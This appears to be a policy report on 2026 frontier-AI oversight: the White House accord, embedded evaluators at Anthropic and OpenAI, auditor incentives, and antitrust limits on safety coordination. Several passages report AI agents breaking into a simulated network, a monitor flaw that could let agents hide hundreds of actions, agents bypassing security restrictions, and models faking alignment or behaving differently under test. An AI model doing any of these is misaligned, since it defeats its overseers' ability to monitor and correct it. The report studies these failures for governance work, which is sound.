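The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord lists four layers of controls and audits, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes each one.

The first layer consists of internal controls. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, both during training and after release. It should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee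 of the board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

Suppose the firm whose model broke into a simulated network had all four. Its monitoring software should have logged the break-in. The internal team would check whether the software had missed other attempts, and the auditor would test the software independently. The directors would read both reports.

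On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, Reuters reported.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
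| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to judge each company's controls against whatever rules that company has already written. The technical controls have no completion date. The White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) promises only "a roadmap and timeline" for them by the end of December.

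Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding" but said the meeting added "heft" to it. The deadlines help a little, because journalists and legislators can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor.

### What the accord leaves open

A company could satisfy the phrase "external auditor or evaluator" with either an accounting firm that checks records or a research group that tries to make a model misbehave, although the two kinds of work require different skills. The accord also doesn't define independence.

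Politics may also affect which reviewer a company chooses. Trump administration officials have distrusted the groups best suited to the work, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. A company that wants good relations with the White House might therefore prefer a consultancy with less experience of frontier models.

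None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may learn only what the company decides to release. The accord also sets no consequence for failure. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes its problems, but if the committee doesn't, nobody else is responsible for stepping in. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord does allow that legislators might write its measures into law.

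A coordinating body could fill some of these gaps by contract. SAFA, for instance, could require its members to use auditors it had qualified and to publish a summary of each audit. It would first have to decide what kind of checking it wanted.

### Document review, external audit and embedded evaluators

Document review is the lightest kind of compliance check. An outsider reads the firm's account of a risk and the evidence behind it, then judges whether the conclusion follows. When METR reviewed an early Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received unpublished evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can spot weak reasoning or a missing test, but can't easily discover something that the firm has left out or doesn't know.

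Reviews can also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. By then, a company that releases models every few months may have moved on to the next model.

Results are easier to compare when one reviewer assesses several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission. The report states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where explicitly noted. Such a statement is useful because readers can otherwise only guess what was redacted.

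An external auditor looks for evidence that a firm follows a given rule. Suppose a firm requires staff to investigate every alert from its monitoring software within a day. An auditor could draw 100 alerts at random and trace what happened to each. Random selection prevents the firm from offering only its best examples. If staff had mishandled 2% of alerts, the sample would include at least one of those cases about 87% of the time. If they had mishandled 0.1%, the auditor would find a case less than 10% of the time, even though a single mishandled alert might be serious.

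The value of an audit also depends on the quality of the rule it checks. The auditor in this example could confirm that staff investigated every alert without learning that the software fails to raise alerts for a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

Embedded evaluators have a better chance of noticing that, because they have continuing, employee-like access and can follow up on anything odd. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses three things. A model can do serious harm inside the company before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by querying the model. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack,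 which began during an internal test, supports its first point.

The best evidence for deeper access comes from a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found a flaw in the monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

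OpenAI apparently hadn't known about these flaws, so a review of its documents would probably have missed them. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They had also assessed the system only as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

Even investigators with deep access can't read all the material they are given. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this problem during their six days on site, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they considered the agents' judgement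 much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Firms also worry that an evaluator who works inside several laboratories could leak one company's methods to another. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. The strictest level restricts information to a closed group within METR. Precautions like this make firms more willing to grant access, but they also make it harder to compare firms, because an evaluator who knows that one company's monitoring is weaker than another's may be unable to tell anyone.

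| | Document review | External audit | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reports, written answers, interviews | The records and systems needed to check each rule | Continuing access to internal tools, models and staff |
| Independence | Reviewers work elsewhere, but the firm supplies the evidence | Auditors choose the samples, but the firm usually chooses the auditors | Evaluators can follow their own leads, but work beside the people they assess |
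| Cost | Lowest: a few people for several weeks | Higher: a team for each audit, and staff time to answer it | Highest: a standing team, office space and security precautions |
| Main blind spots | Anything the firm omits or doesn't know | Dangers that no rule covers; rare failures outside the sample | Material the team has no time to read; anything the firm withholds |

A coordinating body can combine these methods. It could require an annual audit of every member and embed evaluators only at the firms with the most capable models, because embedding is too expensive to use everywhere and few people can do it well.

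### Anthropic's pledge and METR's access

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for other firms. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the bank supervisors who work inside large financial institutions, as the law firm Holland & Knight recounts.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company builds its models.

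METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within those narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. An unreasonable redaction would therefore cause Anthropic some embarrassment.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for external evaluation of frontier models. Evaluators need the expertise to recognise when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence from the company, enough access to see how it trained the model and how the safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

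Most of Anthropic's outside evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Middle-tier evaluators can publish without permission but see less. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing, so they do not meet the company's own fourth condition. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

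The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate, and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also have legal authority. If Anthropic ended METR's access next year, METR could complain publicly but would lack a regulator's power to regain it.

### OpenAI's narrower programme

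OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their different tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

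According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The six will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

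OpenAI's terms are narrower than those Anthropic gave METR. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the outside evaluators' teams and choose which of its staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October.

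NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI had presented them as a way of meeting the White House accord and had not mentioned the promise. The accord is easier to satisfy because it calls only for an independent assessment and lets the company decide how much access to give.

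Still, the November terms improve on the summer pilot in one respect, because Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the new terms, if OpenAI refuses to let Apollo interview the engineers who run a particular system, readers should at least learn that the interviews didn't happen.

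Each evaluator currently negotiates alone with a firm that can choose another evaluator. A coordinating body could strengthen evaluators' position by writing standard terms, because a firm that offered less would then have to explain why. These terms might specify the permitted grounds for redaction, let evaluators choose whom to interview, and require firms to give them minimum notice before ending their access.

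### When the firm picks and pays its auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, even if the client never asks for a favourable report. If one auditor finds ten faults and another finds two, the client can renew only the second auditor's contract, and other auditors will notice. An auditor may also sell the client other services, such as advice on building the controls it later checks, or its staff may hope to work for the client.

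Avoiding developers' fees removes only part of the problem. METR relies mainly on donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so no developer can put it out of business by withholding a payment. But its work depends on access to the laboratories, and a critical report could make developers less likely to invite it back.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when firms no longer choose their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. For roughly half of the plants, chosen at random,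 they assigned the auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, probably because they expected the regulator to see honest figures. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditors. It also comes from a setting where a second team could remeasure the same chimney. But two competent evaluators might disagree about whether an AI model is hiding its intentions, and no instrument would settle the question.

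California and Illinois have each dealt with part of the conflict. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord's third layer with California's new process for validating AI auditors. AB 1405, one of the laws behind that process, creates the state's registry of AI auditors. The bill's 2025 version would have required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before performing certain audits, and let people report auditor misconduct through the agency's website.

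A registry gives auditors a public reputation to protect, so an auditor who writes a dishonest report for one client could lose work with others. But neither a registry nor SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result changes who selects and pays auditors. A firm can obey the ban and still decline to renew a strict auditor's contract.

Illinois's SB 315 addresses a different weakness by making safety audits a legal duty, so a developer that dislikes the available auditors can't go without one, as it can in California. But a legal duty to hire an auditor, which the Gujarat factories already had, also creates steady business for lenient auditors if firms can still choose among them.

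A coordinating body could combine the two states' approaches with the Gujarat method by keeping a pool of qualified auditors, assigning them to members by lot, and paying them from a common fund for fixed terms. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a dozen competent evaluators, the body would have to exclude from each draw anyone who had recently worked for the firm being audited. The firms would also have to accept auditors they hadn't picked. OpenAI's power to approve individual evaluators suggests they would resist this.

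### When compliance pays

Detecting a breach changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm expects to lose something by it. The comparison fits in one line. A firm that cares only about money gains by complying when

C < p(F + L)

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the fine, and L is everything else the firm would lose, such as membership of a useful body, its reputation or cheaper insurance.

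Suppose a standard requires two more weeks of testing before a launch worth $5 billion a year (all figures in this example are invented). The delay costs the firm 2/52 of that, or about $192 million. If the firm has a 50% chance of getting away with an early launch, F and L together must exceed about $385 million before waiting is cheaper.

| Chance of detection (p) | F + L must exceed |
|---|---|
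| 0.1 | $1.92 billion |
| 0.25 | $769 million |
| 0.5 | $385 million |
| 0.9 | $214 million |

Better checking can therefore replace part of a penalty. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5, a penalty one-fifth as large would have the same effect. Members of a consortium may accept evaluators more readily than billion-dollar fines.

However, a penalty that is too small won't deter a firm even if detection is certain. FINRA's record fine of $57 million, for example, would not deter this firm. Under the FRONTIER Act, defying a federal order would cost up to $10 million a day, but the launch would bring in almost $14 million a day, so much of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of prison. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which could exceed $385 million for a company with turnover above about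 $13 billion.

A body like SAFA, which has no announced power to fine anyone, would have to rely almost entirely on L. Expulsion would add little to L. Publicity could add more if customers or investors react, but only if evaluators are free to publish, since an adverse report that stays with a board committee won't lose the company any customers. Insurers could also add to L by charging more, or refusing cover, when a firm has no satisfactory audit. For a launch of this size, the extra premium would have to be very large to matter on its own.

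Lawsuits can also make a detected failure very expensive. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whatever the courts decide, other developers can now see that a record of incidents may lead to legal costs. A firm that expects a lawsuit has more reason to behave well, but also more reason to keep evaluators away from its records.

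The value of C is also uncertain. The delay costs much less than $192 million if customers buy two weeks later, but more if they sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the firm saves the expense of running the model for those customers.

Some safeguards benefit the firm that adopts them. Suppose the extra testing removes a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the firm $5 billion. That benefit is worth $100 million to the firm and lowers the net cost of testing to about $92 million. With a 50% chance of detection, F and L together would need to exceed only about $185 million. A firm may therefore follow rules that protect it from its own accidents while ignoring rules that mainly protect other people. The chemical industry's attempt to regulate itself shows some evidence of this pattern.

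### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry had lost much of the public's trust and expected tougher laws. In 1988 its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada three years earlier. Members had to follow principles and codes on areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and transport.

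In its first decade, the programme had few ways to enforce these rules. Companies assessed their own progress, and although the association could in principle expel members, it did not expel any for poor performance. In the compliance condition, p was low, F was zero and L was small.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the US government each year. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with an estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business. This let them compare a large refinery with a small paint factory, and firms inside the programme with firms outside it.

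The programme tended to attract firms that polluted more than similar firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Because the whole industry was getting cleaner in these years, a member could truthfully advertise falling emissions while lagging behind non-members.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Their comparison doesn't prove that the programme slowed members' progress, since firms choose whether to join and may differ in ways the data don't show. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They estimated that, between 1988 and 2001, plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable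 plants owned by non-members.

By contrast, in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than half. Members seem to have got the most out of the parts of the programme that saved them money. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

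This difference applies fairly directly to AI. Developers already want to prevent theft of their models and stop agents from damaging their own systems, so a coordinating body may only need to spread good methods. A rule that delays a profitable launch to protect strangers from cyber attacks looks more like the chemical industry's rules on emissions. A body would most need outside checks and real penalties for rules of this kind.

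Some trade associations have been stricter. The American forest-products association, for example, had expelled companies that failed to follow its programme. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that the forest-products programme tended to attract cleaner firms, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. Their results suggest that the threat of expulsion affects who joins as well as how members behave. A credible threat makes membership less attractive to firms that want only the label.

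In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company used to hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. A programme can therefore protect its members' reputations without making all of them cleaner. This would be perverse for an AI consortium because it would reduce L, the main penalty it has.

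The chemical association eventually responded to its critics by requiring members, from the mid-2000s, to have outside auditors certify their management systems. If self-assessment had been the programme's main weakness, emissions should then have fallen faster at members' plants than elsewhere. Martina Vidovic, Michael Delgado and Neha Khanna examined this in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) and found no clear improvement attributable to certification.

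One likely reason is that the auditors certified procedures. They checked that a company had goals, responsible managers and a way to correct mistakes, but a plant could have all of these and still release as much pollution as before. The companies also chose and paid their auditors, and were not fined for failing an audit.

Research on Responsible Care has limits as a guide to AI. The chemical studies covered more than a thousand firms, most of them little known to the public, whereas a handful of AI developers attract constant attention, so a breach at one of them may be easier to notice and more embarrassing. But chemical plants had to report their releases to the government every year, so King and Lenox could check the programme's claims against a common measure. AI developers publish nothing equivalent. The accord won't provide such a measure either, because its auditors would assess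 whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". They could find that every control at the firm in the earlier example works as designed without judging whether its model is safe to release.

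## What competition law allows rival firms to agree

A coordinating body that sets tests, qualifies auditors and penalises its members is also a group of competitors making agreements about their products. American competition (antitrust) law limits such agreements even when their purpose is good. These limits matter most for a private consortium like SAFA, because its rules would take effect without a government agency's approval.

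### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the law as covering only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 doesn't apply to decisions that a firm makes alone. Anthropic could postpone its next training run without violating Section 1, but if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to postpone their runs, they would need a legal defence.

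Courts treat some agreements as illegal outright, or "per se". These include agreements among rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers, or limit output for its own sake. A plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and good motives don't excuse it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even though it was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher ones had improved the defence of the poor.

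Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The firms can then point to a competitive benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants win most of these cases, often because the plaintiff fails to show harm.

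Competition law doesn't automatically count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust laws, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts. AI firms therefore can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, but they can argue that a safety rule improves competition, for instance by giving customers reliable information about models they can't test themselves.

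The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations of section 1 of the Sherman Act as crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year for AI services, and a court finds that an unlawful agreement to slow development cut the value of their subscriptions by 5% for one year (all figures are invented). The subscribers lost $120 million, so the firms owe them $360 million, and the subscribers can collect the full amount from any one firm.

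### Sharing a vulnerability or a test

The firm whose model broke into a simulated network could safely tell its rivals about a flaw it found in monitoring software they all use. Its message would contain technical details and nothing about prices or customers, so it would be hard to show that the warning harmed competition.

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered threat signatures, defensive measures and similar technical information. It did not extend that assurance to prices, output, costs or strategic plans. A warning that a model due out in March can break into hospital networks contains both technical information and a firm's launch plans, so a coordinating body would do well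 to remove the launch date before passing it on. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement also reduces the antitrust risk by limiting how shared information can be used.

Adopting a common test is a little riskier, because a test can make a competitor's product look bad. But American courts have long tolerated private standards. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) puts the number of private standard-setting organisations in the United States at about 600. He treats *Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation* as the leading decision on their conduct. In that case, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators sued after the foundation rejected its design, and lost. The court held that a challenger must show either discrimination in favour of its competitors or conduct that was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

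A cyber test that any developer can take on the same terms should meet that standard, especially if each firm decides for itself what to do with the result. The test would be easier to challenge under competition law if only the largest firms could afford to run it.

### Refusing to deal with firms that fail

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If they agreed not to host any model that failed SAFA's cyber test, SAFA would gain power over developers that had never joined, a power that a consortium otherwise lacks. The agreement could also put a small developer out of business.

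A group boycott is an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with another firm. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the gas industry's association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed and treated the alleged boycott as illegal per se. Courts have since become more lenient, and Hovenkamp writes that they now judge genuine standards under the rule of reason. But they can still condemn a boycott outright if the group controls something its competitors need, and three of the largest cloud companies acting together might well be such a group.

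FINRA can exclude brokers because federal securities law authorizes it to and the SEC reviews its actions. Without that supervision, a stock exchange can break antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, without explaining why or giving the firms a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. SAFA would face a similar antitrust risk if no agency supervised it.

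Each cloud company could still read SAFA's published results and decide separately whether to host the model, and each insurer could do the same before offering cover. The legal risk begins when companies promise one another what they will do.

### When members capture the standard-setter

The Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a firm can use a standards body against a competitor. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel began selling a competing device with a short time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive who sat on the relevant committee of the engineering society helped draft a letter asking whether a delay met the society's safety code. The committee's chairman also helped draft the letter, and then wrote the reply. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used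 the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society gained nothing from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for the society, which is why customers believed them. The Court wanted standards bodies to have a strong incentive to prevent such abuse.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. Although the recruits had followed the association's rules, the US Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the steel companies stand, because firms with a financial interest can't fill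 a private standards body with their supporters and then claim the legal protection given to lobbying. Asking a legislature for the same rule is generally lawful, even when the motive is to hurt a competitor.

Under *Hydrolevel*, SAFA could have to pay damages for what a member's engineer did in its name, for example if an OpenAI employee chaired a committee that declared a competitor's model unsafe on weak evidence. SAFA could reduce this risk by keeping members' staff out of decisions about rival models, giving written reasons and hearing appeals. *Allied Tube* suggests that fair voting rules aren't enough to protect the members if interested firms can control who votes. Giving independent experts real votes would therefore provide SAFA with some legal protection as well as credibility.

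### Delaying releases together

A pacing agreement is the riskiest of the four. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat one as a restriction on output, and condemn it outright if its only purpose was to slow development. It contrasts a collective promise to slow development with joint investment in safety research, which is much easier to defend if each company still sets its own timetable.

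The closest American precedent is a lawsuit from January 1969, in which the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing to hold back the development and installation of devices to reduce smog. The defendants settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing. Similarly, in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An American waiver would not protect AI firms from such a case in Europe.

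AI firms could point out that a pacing agreement would hold back a danger, whereas the carmakers held back a protection. That distinction matters morally, but *Professional Engineers* makes it a weak legal defence. Hovenkamp thinks courts might make an exception for a serious enough threat. He objects on economic grounds, because competitors who set the pace of innovation together will choose the most profitable pace, which is almost certainly much slower than the best pace for the public.

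How competition law treats an agreement also depends on its terms. The minimum wait in the earlier five-firm example, which applies to every model with Critical cyber abilities, is close to a plain limit on output. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei proposed a more conditional rule. Under his proposal, a model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass agreed alignment checks before its developer could continue. Such a checkpoint resembles a product standard, because a firm that does the safety work quickly can move ahead of its rivals. Hovenkamp writes that members of a standards organisation may agree not to deploy a product that the organisation has identified as unsafe. This argument is weaker for Amodei's other suggestions, which include limits on computing power for training and on using AI to improve AI, because those limits would bind a firm however safe its models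 were.

### What the National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers

Congress passed a law in 1984 to reassure companies that wanted to do research together, and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge covered ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss. In the subscription example, the Act would reduce damages from $360 million to $120 million if the conduct were covered.

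Joint work on an evaluation or a method for monitoring agents would probably qualify as research. But the Act doesn't make a harmful agreement lawful, and it doesn't cover much of what a pacing agreement would contain. It excludes restrictions on the partners' other research unless needed to protect proprietary information. It also excludes most exchanges about costs, prices and marketing that the research doesn't require. Holland & Knight calls the protection "only partial" and recommends that firms considering a pacing agreement talk to the government.

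Another gap in the 2004 extension is that it protects a standards organisation but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the organisation must be open, balance different interests, offer due process and appeals, and work by consensus. A SAFA controlled by three developers would struggle to meet the balance requirement.

### Asking the Justice Department in advance

A firm that is unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review. It describes the proposed conduct in writing, supplies documents, and answers questions from the department's lawyers. The department then publishes a letter that usually indicates whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC offers a similar service through advisory opinions.

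The procedure covers only future conduct, so a firm can't use it to clear an agreement already in operation. The department can also change its position, and a favourable letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. According to Mondaq, courts may still find such guidance persuasive.

Reviews often take months, which is too slow for a dispute about a model due out in three weeks. The agencies have worked faster in an emergency. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 within seven days, and in early April the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical distributors to work together on supplies. SAFA could avoid much of the delay by asking for approval of its procedures before it needed to use them. A letter covering shared tests and incident reports looks achievable, but the department would have much more trouble approving a joint delay.

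### The dispute over a waiver

AI developers had wanted clearer rules for some time. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The issue became prominent only after Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the laboratories or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

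Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the collaboration to airlines helping one another on safety, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports.

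The two companies disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, much of which the law already allows. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request as one to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Both could be right, but OpenAI's assurance wouldn't cover a conversation that moved from test results to launch dates.

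The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to giving AI companies an exemption along with the new regulations they were also seeking. He thought the companies wanted barriers to keep out challengers, which he called "moat digging". According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His suspicion has some basis, because expensive safety duties are a greater burden for a small developer than for Google. It applies less well to a narrow waiver for discussing vulnerabilities, especially if smaller firms can join the discussion.

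Two officials from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, as arguing that existing law can deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Khan's answer depends mostly on enforcement after a product has caused harm, as Hovenkamp points out, while a safety standard is meant to prevent it. Kanter's argument is stronger on information sharing, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern that a firm which slows down alone will fall behind.

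Smaller developers worried about which companies would take part in the meetings. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, The Indian Express reported. Including companies like his would partly answer this objection and make the resulting standards easier to defend in court. But these firms would have less to lose from a slowdown in frontier development, and they might vote for a stricter slowdown than the leading firms would accept.

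The Justice Department was more receptive. Stanley Woodward, its third-ranking official, who was also running the antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance. Any frontier laboratory could have a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. If so, at least some companies have sought much more than Amodei's narrow waiver.

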